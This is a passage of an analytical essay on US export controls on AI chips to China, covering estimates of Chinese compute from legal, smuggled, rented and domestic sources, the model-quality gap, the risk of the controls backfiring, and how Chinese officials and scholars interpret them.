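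Ling Chen and Miles Evers apply the theory to supply chains in *"Wars without Gun Smoke"* (2023). They argue that as two powers approach parity, both have reason to separate their economies. The leading state's most valuable companies lose from the separation and resist it, while the rising state's less advanced companies gain protected customers and cooperate. This makes it harder for the leading state to use trade as a weapon just when its officials most want to. Huang's lobbying fits this argument closely, as does Huawei and SMIC's interest in a market without Nvidia. The argument explains less about 2022 to 2024, when Washington tightened the rules every year over the objections of leading American companies.

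Jeffrey Ding accepts that technology causes power transitions, but in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that how widely an economy adopts a general-purpose technology matters much more in the long run than inventing it first. If he is right, a policy that protects the lead of a few American laboratories protects the wrong advantage. Adoption also depends on compute, though, since a factory or hospital that uses AI needs chips to run it.

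Other scholars reject power transition theory itself. In *China, the U.S., and the Power-Transition Theory* (2008), Steve Chan argued that rising states usually have good reason to wait and that states already in decline have more often started the wars. This criticism damages the theory but leaves the preventive reading intact, because that reading also holds that the declining state will act.

Michael Beckley's objection is more damaging. In *The Power of Nations* (2018) he argued that common measures such as total economic output exaggerate China's strength because they leave out the cost of feeding, policing and defending a very large population. On his figures the United States was much further ahead than most people assumed. If no general power shift was coming, there was less to prevent. This is a strong argument about whether the controls were wise, but weaker evidence about the motive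 behind them, because officials act on the forecasts they believe, and in 2021 their own commission forecast that China could take the lead in AI within ten years.

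## Whether the controls slow China's AI development

The controls can prevent a shift in AI power only if they keep chips out of Chinese hands, leave Chinese labs with less compute than they would otherwise have, make their models worse as a result, and thereby leave China economically or militarily weaker. The evidence is fairly good on chips and compute, mixed on model quality, and thin on economic and military power.

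### China's share of the world's compute

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one and an H20 as about 0.15. The unit ignores memory and software, so it undercounts the H20, which is unusually good at running trained models, and probably overcounts Chinese chips, whose software is harder to use.

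Counting chips without adjusting for their performance is misleading. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. But 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s or a planned successor. If all of them were H20s, they would have only as much computing power as about 285,000 H100s.

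Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, largely because they cover different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a dataset of known AI supercomputers and China had 15%. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excludes smuggled and rented ones. A later count from customs records, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, finds that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

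The newsletter ChinaTalk published the broadest count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in spring 2026. It added up the chips Chinese companies get through every route and compared the result with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2% |
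| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 2% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 5% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 5% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 14% |

Epoch's 5% matches ChinaTalk's 14% once about 3% is added for smuggled chips, 1% for smaller Chinese chipmakers and 5% for rented chips. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, also came to about 2.8 million. The two ChinaTalk estimates could agree by luck, because both are very uncertain, and ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within an order of magnitude. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

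How much the controls contributed to this gap depends on what China would have bought without them. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had historically provided 20–25% of its data centre revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept that share, China would now have perhaps a fifth of the world's compute, or slightly less because Google and others design many of their own chips. By this rough comparison, the controls have cut China's share by a quarter to a half. But the share might have fallen anyway, because American companies have increased their spending so fast since 2023.

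### Smuggled and rented chips

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so resellers work fairly openly and reporters have interviewed dozens of them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, multiplied the number of known resellers by plausible sales per reseller. They estimated that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000.

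Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined a version of that method with a second one, which starts from indictments and press investigations involving chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Those allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch reduced the figure to account for false claims and chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI compute in China.

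The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates of diverted compute broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure into 2025, and Epoch based its resale model on CNAS's work. Two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other concerning Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the diverted compute on Epoch's list. Most of the allegations remain unproven. Customs data offer a partial check, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

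Renting is harder to estimate because cloud companies do not disclose how much they sell to Chinese customers. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that rented chips made up over a third of Chinese compute. In November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimate to about a fifth. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that rentals could reach a quarter of Chinese compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

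Rented chips are newer than most chips in China and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of China's compute suitable for training the most advanced models, with the rented part equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to import. Singh names the laboratories as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group.

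DePue inferred this from the models without seeing the chips. There is a second source for one model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell servers in Thailand, and attributed this to the White House. Training there did not necessarily break American rules, because BIS and its critics dispute whether those rules already covered rentals. Some Blackwell chips have also turned up inside China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions B300s in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom.

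If these claims are right, China's best laboratories had access to the most useful chips until late 2026 despite the controls, and they still preferred American chips to Huawei's, so closing the rental route should hurt them. ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule is worth about six months of American lead if the Commerce Department enforces it.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to an Epoch AI study updated in September. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, which are much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's will equal 23 million, so Huawei's will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei's output at only 1–2% of American production, a figure cited by David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson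 Institute.

US export decisions can change China's supply of AI chips faster than Huawei can. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for China, which, if delivered, would have roughly matched Huawei's entire output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

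Memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output. Only about 240,000 of its chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and nearly all the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms smuggled in or bought before the American restrictions of December 2024. Those firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks by then. Epoch expects this foreign supply to run out in 2026, and estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

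Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC prints fine circuits in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips came out in working order, up from about 20% a year earlier.

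Huawei has since reduced the two pieces of silicon in its main chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each. Defects fall roughly at random on a wafer, so the chance that a piece has none shrinks exponentially as its area grows. If 40% of the larger pieces work, about 58% of the smaller ones should. Huawei gets more usable silicon from each wafer, but a smaller piece does less computation. The most capable version of the new chip, the Ascend 950DT, has roughly half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

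Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area. Such systems work well only if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge them. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

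Chinese companies give conflicting accounts of how well domestic chips work. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from August 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. DeepSeek, however, never completed a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It now plans to train its V5 model, due in 2027, mainly on the Ascend 950. If V5 comes close to the best American models, that will be stronger evidence that Huawei's chips work well than any company's announcement.

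### Why the models differ less than the compute

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, seemed to narrow the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best proprietary ones. It still ranked below the leaders, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

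Seven months looks too short for a country with a fifth of its rival's compute, but the arithmetic of AI progress makes it less surprising. The world's new AI compute has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by roughly half every eight months, as an Epoch study of 2024 estimated for language models. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by another 2.8 a year. Together, the two trends increase effective compute about sevenfold a year. If Chinese laboratories use the same methods with a fifth of the compute, their lag should be:

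lag = ln(5) ÷ ln(7) ≈ 0.83 years, or about ten months

This calculation assumes that methods spread immediately and that laboratories in both countries use the same fraction of their country's compute. Methods do spread quickly through published papers and distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission.

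The second assumption is less accurate, and the lag is probably shorter than it implies. Most AI compute is used outside the leading laboratories, for purposes such as advertising, recommendations and ordinary cloud services. A Chinese laboratory with one large cluster can therefore compete with an American one even if China has far less compute overall. CSIS argues that concentrated capacity is a better measure than national totals, and that China already had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. But if current trends continue, CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, and China will struggle to assemble that many from smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips.

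The compute shortage also has effects that benchmarks don't measure. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot nearly reached its server limit and stopped taking new subscriptions until it could add capacity. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' orders used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a lot to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent told investors in late 2025 that a shortage of AI chips was holding down its capital spending.

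These executives may have hoped to persuade Washington to sell more chips, but they also had reason to look strong to investors and Beijing, so their admissions deserve some weight. By mid-2026 the mood had changed a little. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Laboratories had reorganised around it, partly by assigning engineers to adapt models to domestic chips.

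### Economic and military effects

China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*. A shortage of compute for serving customers would produce such a gap, but so would lower prices, free open-weight models and Chinese companies' reluctance to pay for software. No one has measured how much each contributes.

Chinese policy also relies less than American policy on having the best model. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese officials and companies were focusing on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products such as robots, partly because compute and capital were limited. If Ding is right about the importance of adoption, this may be a good strategy, and the controls may have pushed China towards it.

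The public evidence is weakest on how the controls affect China's military power. In January 2024 Reuters reviewed government tenders and found that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips. Many military tasks, such as recognising a vehicle in a drone image, need only small models, and the armed forces can claim the country's best chips first. The controls therefore probably affect them mainly by making compute scarcer for everyone in China. No public study has measured the effect on any Chinese weapon or on China's chance of winning a war, which is the quantity that matters in Fearon's model.

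### The protected market

Critics such as Sacks and Huang argue that the controls create a captive market for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei gains both revenue and customers whose complaints help it fix its software. Epoch thinks this feedback cycle could make Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest, although the cycle has barely started. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market this year.

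Defenders reply that China was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, became known for the goal of making 70% of the country's chips by 2025. But the controls may have contributed to the fund's later growth. Its first round raised about 139 billion yuan, its second, in 2019, about 204 billion, and its third, in 2024, 344 billion.

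Before 2022, Beijing could pay companies to make chips but struggled to find buyers for them, and the controls helped solve that problem. Beijing now also protects the market for domestic chips itself. According to Sinolytics, a consultancy, state-backed data centres must use domestic chips, and subsidies cover up to half of their electricity bills. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese orders by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Lifting the American ban would therefore not restore the market Nvidia had in 2022.

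The objection is also weak for now because supply limits Huawei's sales. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so extra customers don't help it, and a 90% share means less in a market that is short of chips. The captive market will matter more once Chinese firms have enough memory to expand production and need buyers for the extra chips.

Economists have studied earlier American restrictions on Chinese firms, mostly those that followed the listing of Huawei and others from 2018 onwards. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar firms. The affected suppliers were more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that Washington had not targeted, and did not replace them with buyers in the United States or friendly countries.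 Their shares fell relative to the market, a total loss of about $130 billion, and their profits, borrowing and employment fell too. The controls cut off more Chinese companies from American suppliers than Washington intended, which gives untargeted firms a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

The evidence from patents is mixed. In a 2024 World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola, Mattoo and Timmis found that American restrictions reduced the number and quality of patents filed by the Chinese firms they affected, mainly because those firms worked less with American inventors. Han, Jiang and Mei used patent records to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated. They found that greater separation was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity and market value for Chinese firms. This may mean that firms were reinventing things they could once buy. Neither study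 is about AI chips, and most of the data come from before October 2022, so they show what restrictions can do but don't measure the effect of the current ones.

In *U.S. Export Control Policies on China's Semiconductor Industry*, Chen (2025) concluded from a review of the policy record that the controls had delayed China's most advanced chips and raised its research costs, but had also strengthened its determination to replace foreign technology. Determination is hard to measure, so a better test will be whether Chinese firms can expand memory and chip production faster than earlier plans suggested.

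### The timing argument

The controls take effect immediately, while any benefit to Chinese chipmakers builds over years. The net effect of the controls therefore depends on when AI changes the balance of power. If that happens within a few years, the United States gains from China's shortage, and China's chip industry grows too late to matter. If it takes a decade or more, China may by then have an independent industry that Washington can no longer restrict.

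Suppose the United States starts with five times China's compute and multiplies its own by 2.5 every year. With free trade, China keeps pace and the ratio stays at five to one. Under the controls, China multiplies its compute by only 1.5 a year, about the rate implied by Sinolytics' projection of 788 exaflops in mid-2025 and 2,782 by 2028. Suppose also that Chinese factories overcome their bottlenecks after three years, and China's compute then quadruples every year.

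| Years from start | US–China ratio with free trade | US–China ratio under controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.5 |

The controls widen the American lead for three years, then the lead shrinks until it falls below the free-trade level. That crossover comes at:

T = s × [1 + ln(g(US) ÷ g(slow)) ÷ ln(g(fast) ÷ g(US))]

Here s is the length of the slow period, and the g terms are the factors by which compute grows each year in the United States, in China during the slow period, and in China during the fast period, in that order. With the figures above, T is about 6.3 years. It rises to 10.4 years if the slow period lasts five years, or to 11.4 years if the slow period lasts three years but China's later growth is threefold instead of fourfold. If China's compute never grows faster than America's, the controls never backfire.

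Fourfold annual growth has some basis in Epoch's most optimistic scenario, where Huawei's output rises from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to 12–18 million in 2030, multiplying by 3.5 to 4.2 each year. But this is growth in annual output from a very low base. A country's total stock of compute would grow more slowly, so the example favors the critics.

After three years, the controls have made the ratio of American to Chinese compute about 4.6 times larger than it would be under free trade. With effective compute growing sevenfold a year, this suggests they have added roughly nine months to China's lag. The delay could be longer if laboratories with less compute also discover fewer new methods, and shorter if Chinese companies keep renting American chips.

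The weakest assumption in the argument that the controls will backfire is that China's chip industry will grow fast only because of them. If Beijing would have built the industry anyway, China would also reach that fast growth under free trade, while still importing chips, and the controls would never leave the United States worse off. The argument therefore requires showing how much of China's later growth the controls caused, and nobody has done that convincingly.

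According to CSIS, controls on new chip sales do little while Chinese laboratories can still train leading models on chips already in China. The controls start to slow development once training needs more chips than China can gather, and stop slowing it once Chinese factories can supply them. On that view, the controls matter most in a period that begins in the late 2020s, and they might do little if decisive AI arrived next year.

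The end of the slowdown is harder to predict, but the controls seem unlikely to backfire soon. Even in Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make less than a fifth as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia should make in 2028.

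## How China interprets the controls

Chinese officials describe the chip controls as containment, a lasting American policy of limiting China's overall power. If they believe this, they have little reason to think that any concession would end the controls. If they privately attribute the controls to bargaining tactics or disputes in Washington, they have reason to wait or bargain.

Evidence of how China interprets the controls comes from official statements, the writing of Chinese scholars and the government's conduct. Official statements show the public position that Beijing would find awkward to abandon, but officials choose their words for effect. Scholars disagree with each other more than officials do, within limits that censors set. Conduct is the best guide because it usually requires giving something up, although different beliefs can lead to the same act.

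### What officials have said

Xi Jinping worried about foreign technology well before the controls began. In April 2016 he told a meeting on internet policy that dependence on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. In May 2018 he told scientists that China could not get such technology by asking, buying or begging for it. The United States had just barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American parts because it had broken a settlement over sanctions violations. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. Trump lifted the ban after Xi raised it with him. Chinese leaders could conclude from the case that losing American suppliers could cripple a large Chinese company and that an appeal to the president could undo the damage.

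Xi's best-known remark on American policy came on 6 March 2023, five months after the first large chip rule. He told business representatives at China's annual political meetings that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, creating severe challenges for its development. He rarely named the United States so directly in public. But the economy was weak and many private business owners were anxious, so blaming Washington was useful at home.

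Xi Jinping told President Biden in California in November 2023 that suppressing China's technology was a way to contain its development and deprive its people of their right to develop. A year later in Lima, he listed the right to development among four "red lines", along with Taiwan, human rights and China's political system.

Xi has been much milder with Trump. At Busan in South Korea in October 2025, where the two agreed a trade truce, he said that China's development was compatible with Trump's aim of making America great again. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released the remote access rule, Xi said that disagreements they could not resolve at once "should be managed constructively". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* takes this as a veiled reference to the rule. The new controls on renting chips were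 stricter than any Biden had imposed, yet Xi complained less. His language seems to follow his relations with the American president more closely than the severity of the controls, so it is a poor measure of what he thinks the controls are for.

The Commerce Ministry makes most of the detailed complaints. On 4 June 2026, after BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, the ministry's spokesperson urged Washington to stop its "discriminatory measures" but did not threaten to retaliate, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). On 17 November, the ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", as translated in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

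China's commerce ministry also claimed that the new rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* reports this as a claim that the rule "violated understandings". The Chinese text, in ifeng's *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应* (2026), is slightly softer, which left room to keep the 2025 truce alive. The ministry said the rule departed from (*beili*, 背离) an "important consensus" between the leaders, and did not use *weifan* (违反), the usual word for breaking a rule or agreement. The truce's published terms cover tariffs, rare earths and the Affiliates Rule and contain no promise about rented chips, so the ministry was reading the truce broadly, as an understanding that neither side would add new restrictions.

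Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on the same day the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. In the narrower sense, coercion is pressure that ends when the target complies. That doesn't describe the rule well, because Washington attached no demand to it, but Chinese officials use the word for almost any economic pressure. If they meant it in the narrower sense, it would contradict their claim that Washington is containing China, since a government that contains a rival isn't waiting for it to comply.

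### AI or development as a whole

Chinese officials have mostly treated the controls as an attack on China's development in general. Xi's complaints in 2023 and 2024 were about development. In its statement of 17 November 2026, the Commerce Ministry mentioned semiconductors, companies and supply chains but not AI, even though BIS had put "super intelligence technology" in the title of its press release.

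AI became more prominent in 2026, at first through a separate dispute in which American officials accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models and threatened sanctions. In July the Commerce Ministry called this "AI hegemonism" and said that some Chinese models were already in the lead, according to Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026). In September it accused the United States of seeking a "compute monopoly", under which America alone would win. The Chinese text is in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026). On 1 December the ministry made the same argument about the chip rules, saying that Washington was trying to suppress China's AI development.

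The ministry made that last complaint alongside many others, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. It also objected to more than 20 measures by the American telecommunications regulator since the Busan summit, to sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and to proposed limits on American investment in China. Officials who see all of these as one campaign will not be reassured that the chip rules alone are narrow. Yellen and Sullivan defended the controls in 2023 by pointing out how much trade they left untouched, but Beijing judges them together with Washington's other restrictions.

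Chinese officials almost never answer the American argument about weapons. They say that Washington "overstretches" national security, without elaborating. They may think the argument is a pretext, or they may want to avoid discussing what the Chinese armed forces do with AI.

### What scholars and analysts disagree about

Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, sees American strategy as fixed. He told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen summit was the friendliest of 2026 but would not change Washington's fundamental choice to compete with China, and he warned against "excessive illusions".

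Others see a divided American government that Beijing can wait out. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports Chen Hong of East China Normal University as saying BIS had issued the November rule hastily, and that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving American policy. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, made the same point more diplomatically in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). He said American agencies have "different practices" and China was showing patience while Washington decided what it wanted.

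These two views are compatible, since American officials could agree on the rivalry and still disagree about the H200. The US government has kept its controls on equipment and memory steady, which supports Zhu's view, but has changed its mind about second-best chips, which supports Chen's.

A third group argues that American pressure has helped China. Li (2025), a professor at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argues in *Conceptualizing China–U.S. rivalry through the lens of globalization* that the United States is trying to change a world economy that benefits China more than the United States. He compares this with the 1980s, when he thinks Washington used its monetary power to contain Japan. He says China is harder to contain because so many countries depend on it as a supplier and customer, and that an embargo will mainly speed up its drive for technological independence. He cites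 Huawei's phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip as an example.

Li is probably right that the controls increased China's determination. His argument from interdependence is weaker for AI chips than for most goods, because China depends on a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries more than they depend on China. A phone chip is also much easier to produce in useful numbers than the large chips that train AI models.

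Some Chinese commentators who welcome the shift to domestic chips admit its limits. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua said that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed the shift. Xiang Ligang, another industry analyst, conceded in the same article that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, was blunter. He said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

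Censorship limits what such texts can show. In January 2022 Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies published a report on technological competition that concluded decoupling would hurt both countries and probably hurt China more. The report disappeared from the institute's website within days. The institute's president, Wang Jisi, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that many Chinese believed fear and envy drove the United States to contain China. That motive is close to the one in the preventive reading.

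Xiang could publicly admit that China is behind, so censors don't forbid all pessimism. Arguing in print that China's own military build-up had justified the controls, or that self-reliance was a mistake, would be far riskier. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of these arguments about how many Chinese experts accept them. State newspapers also choose which experts to quote, and foreign newspapers tend to call the same few professors. Disagreement about tactics is more informative, because the authorities evidently allow it and may even want to hear it.

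### Minerals and rare earths

China's export controls usually followed American ones. Days after the Dutch government published its restrictions on lithography machines in 2023, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, would require licences from August. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36% of the world's antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited by The Straits Times.

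The 2024 ban had little visible effect on American policy, and the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule the next month. China's later restrictions on rare earths had more effect. These metals go into the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers soon had to stop production lines.

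On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China went much further by claiming authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This approach was similar to the American foreign direct product rule. China also said it would review case by case any export meant for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses, one of the few Chinese measures that singled out AI. Three weeks later, at Busan, China paused the October controls and suspended the 2024 ban, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

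In the terms used for American policy, these measures are coercion. Beijing imposed them in response to specific American acts and suspended them when Washington gave something in return. Its ban on selling dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American armed forces is an exception. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that this part of the 2024 notice has stayed in force throughout. Beijing thus combines denial aimed at the other side's military with ordinary trade, as the Biden administration did, but on a much smaller scale.

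Beijing's willingness to suspend its mineral controls in exchange for suspension of the Affiliates Rule suggests that it thought at least some American controls were negotiable, and the trade showed that they were. Had it been certain that American strategy was fixed, it would have had less to gain from coercion, though it might still have used mineral controls to deter the next restriction or make it more damaging to the United States.

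### Refusing the H20

Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again in July 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip that could let an outsider track it or shut it down. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to require exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and nobody has published evidence of any.

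Regulators then questioned Tencent, ByteDance and others about why they were buying H20s, and in September they told leading companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. That autumn the internet regulator sent inspection teams to major ports. The teams first looked for the H20 and another chip designed for China, then widened the search to all advanced semiconductors, including smuggled ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*. By looking for smuggled chips, Chinese customs officers were in effect helping to enforce the American ban.

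The *Financial Times* reported that regulators acted partly because some Chinese leaders felt insulted by Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted". The insult may have affected the timing, but it hardly explains a policy that lasted more than a year and extended to a much better chip. Lutnick had also described a real strategy. If the United States hoped to slow Huawei by selling chips, a Chinese official who believed Lutnick would have refused them even if the remark had been polite.

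### Refusing the H200

The H200 was harder for China to turn down than the H20 because it is far more powerful. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that in December 2025 Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips. Some officials feared that imports would slow the progress of domestic chips, according to a Reuters report in Sing Tao Headline's *据报英伟达拟明年2月中 向中国出口H200晶片* (2025).

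By July 2026, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia chips for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Beijing has since let in only small numbers, leaving a reported 600,000 in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. If that uncertain count is right, the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

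Chinese companies wanted the H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports, from a congressional committee's summary of the lawyer's testimony, that he passed on to American officials changes Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested to the US Commerce Department's planned conditions on the sales. The refusal was therefore the Chinese government's decision, against the wishes of the country's leading AI companies.

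The market price gives a rough ceiling on what going without the chips cost China. A price rise of 4 million yuan per eight-chip server is 500,000 yuan per chip, or 300 billion yuan for 600,000 chips. That is not far below the 344 billion yuan in the third round of China's national chip fund. The true cost must be lower, perhaps much lower, because so many extra chips would have brought the price down. Even a third of that would be a large sum for a country short of compute to give up.

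### Why a state that wants chips refuses them

Fear of back doors explains only part of the policy. It is a good reason to keep Nvidia chips out of government and military systems. But if Beijing thought Washington could switch off or spy on any H200, it would not have let China's largest internet companies use them to train their best models.

Beijing may also have been holding out for something better. It turned down the H20, and within months Washington offered the H200. Beijing then turned down most of the H200s too, so if it was bargaining, it must have wanted something else, most likely high-bandwidth memory. In 2025, Chinese officials had asked for looser controls on this memory, which China could use to make its own AI chips. A Tencent news report, quoted in HK01's *NVIDIA首批H200晶片明年2月交付中國廠商 總值或高達140億元*, said Washington would sell China the H200 but would not let it make a chip as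 good. In the same report, the semiconductor consultant Wu Zihao said that China could never become independent by relying on "second-best" solutions from outside.

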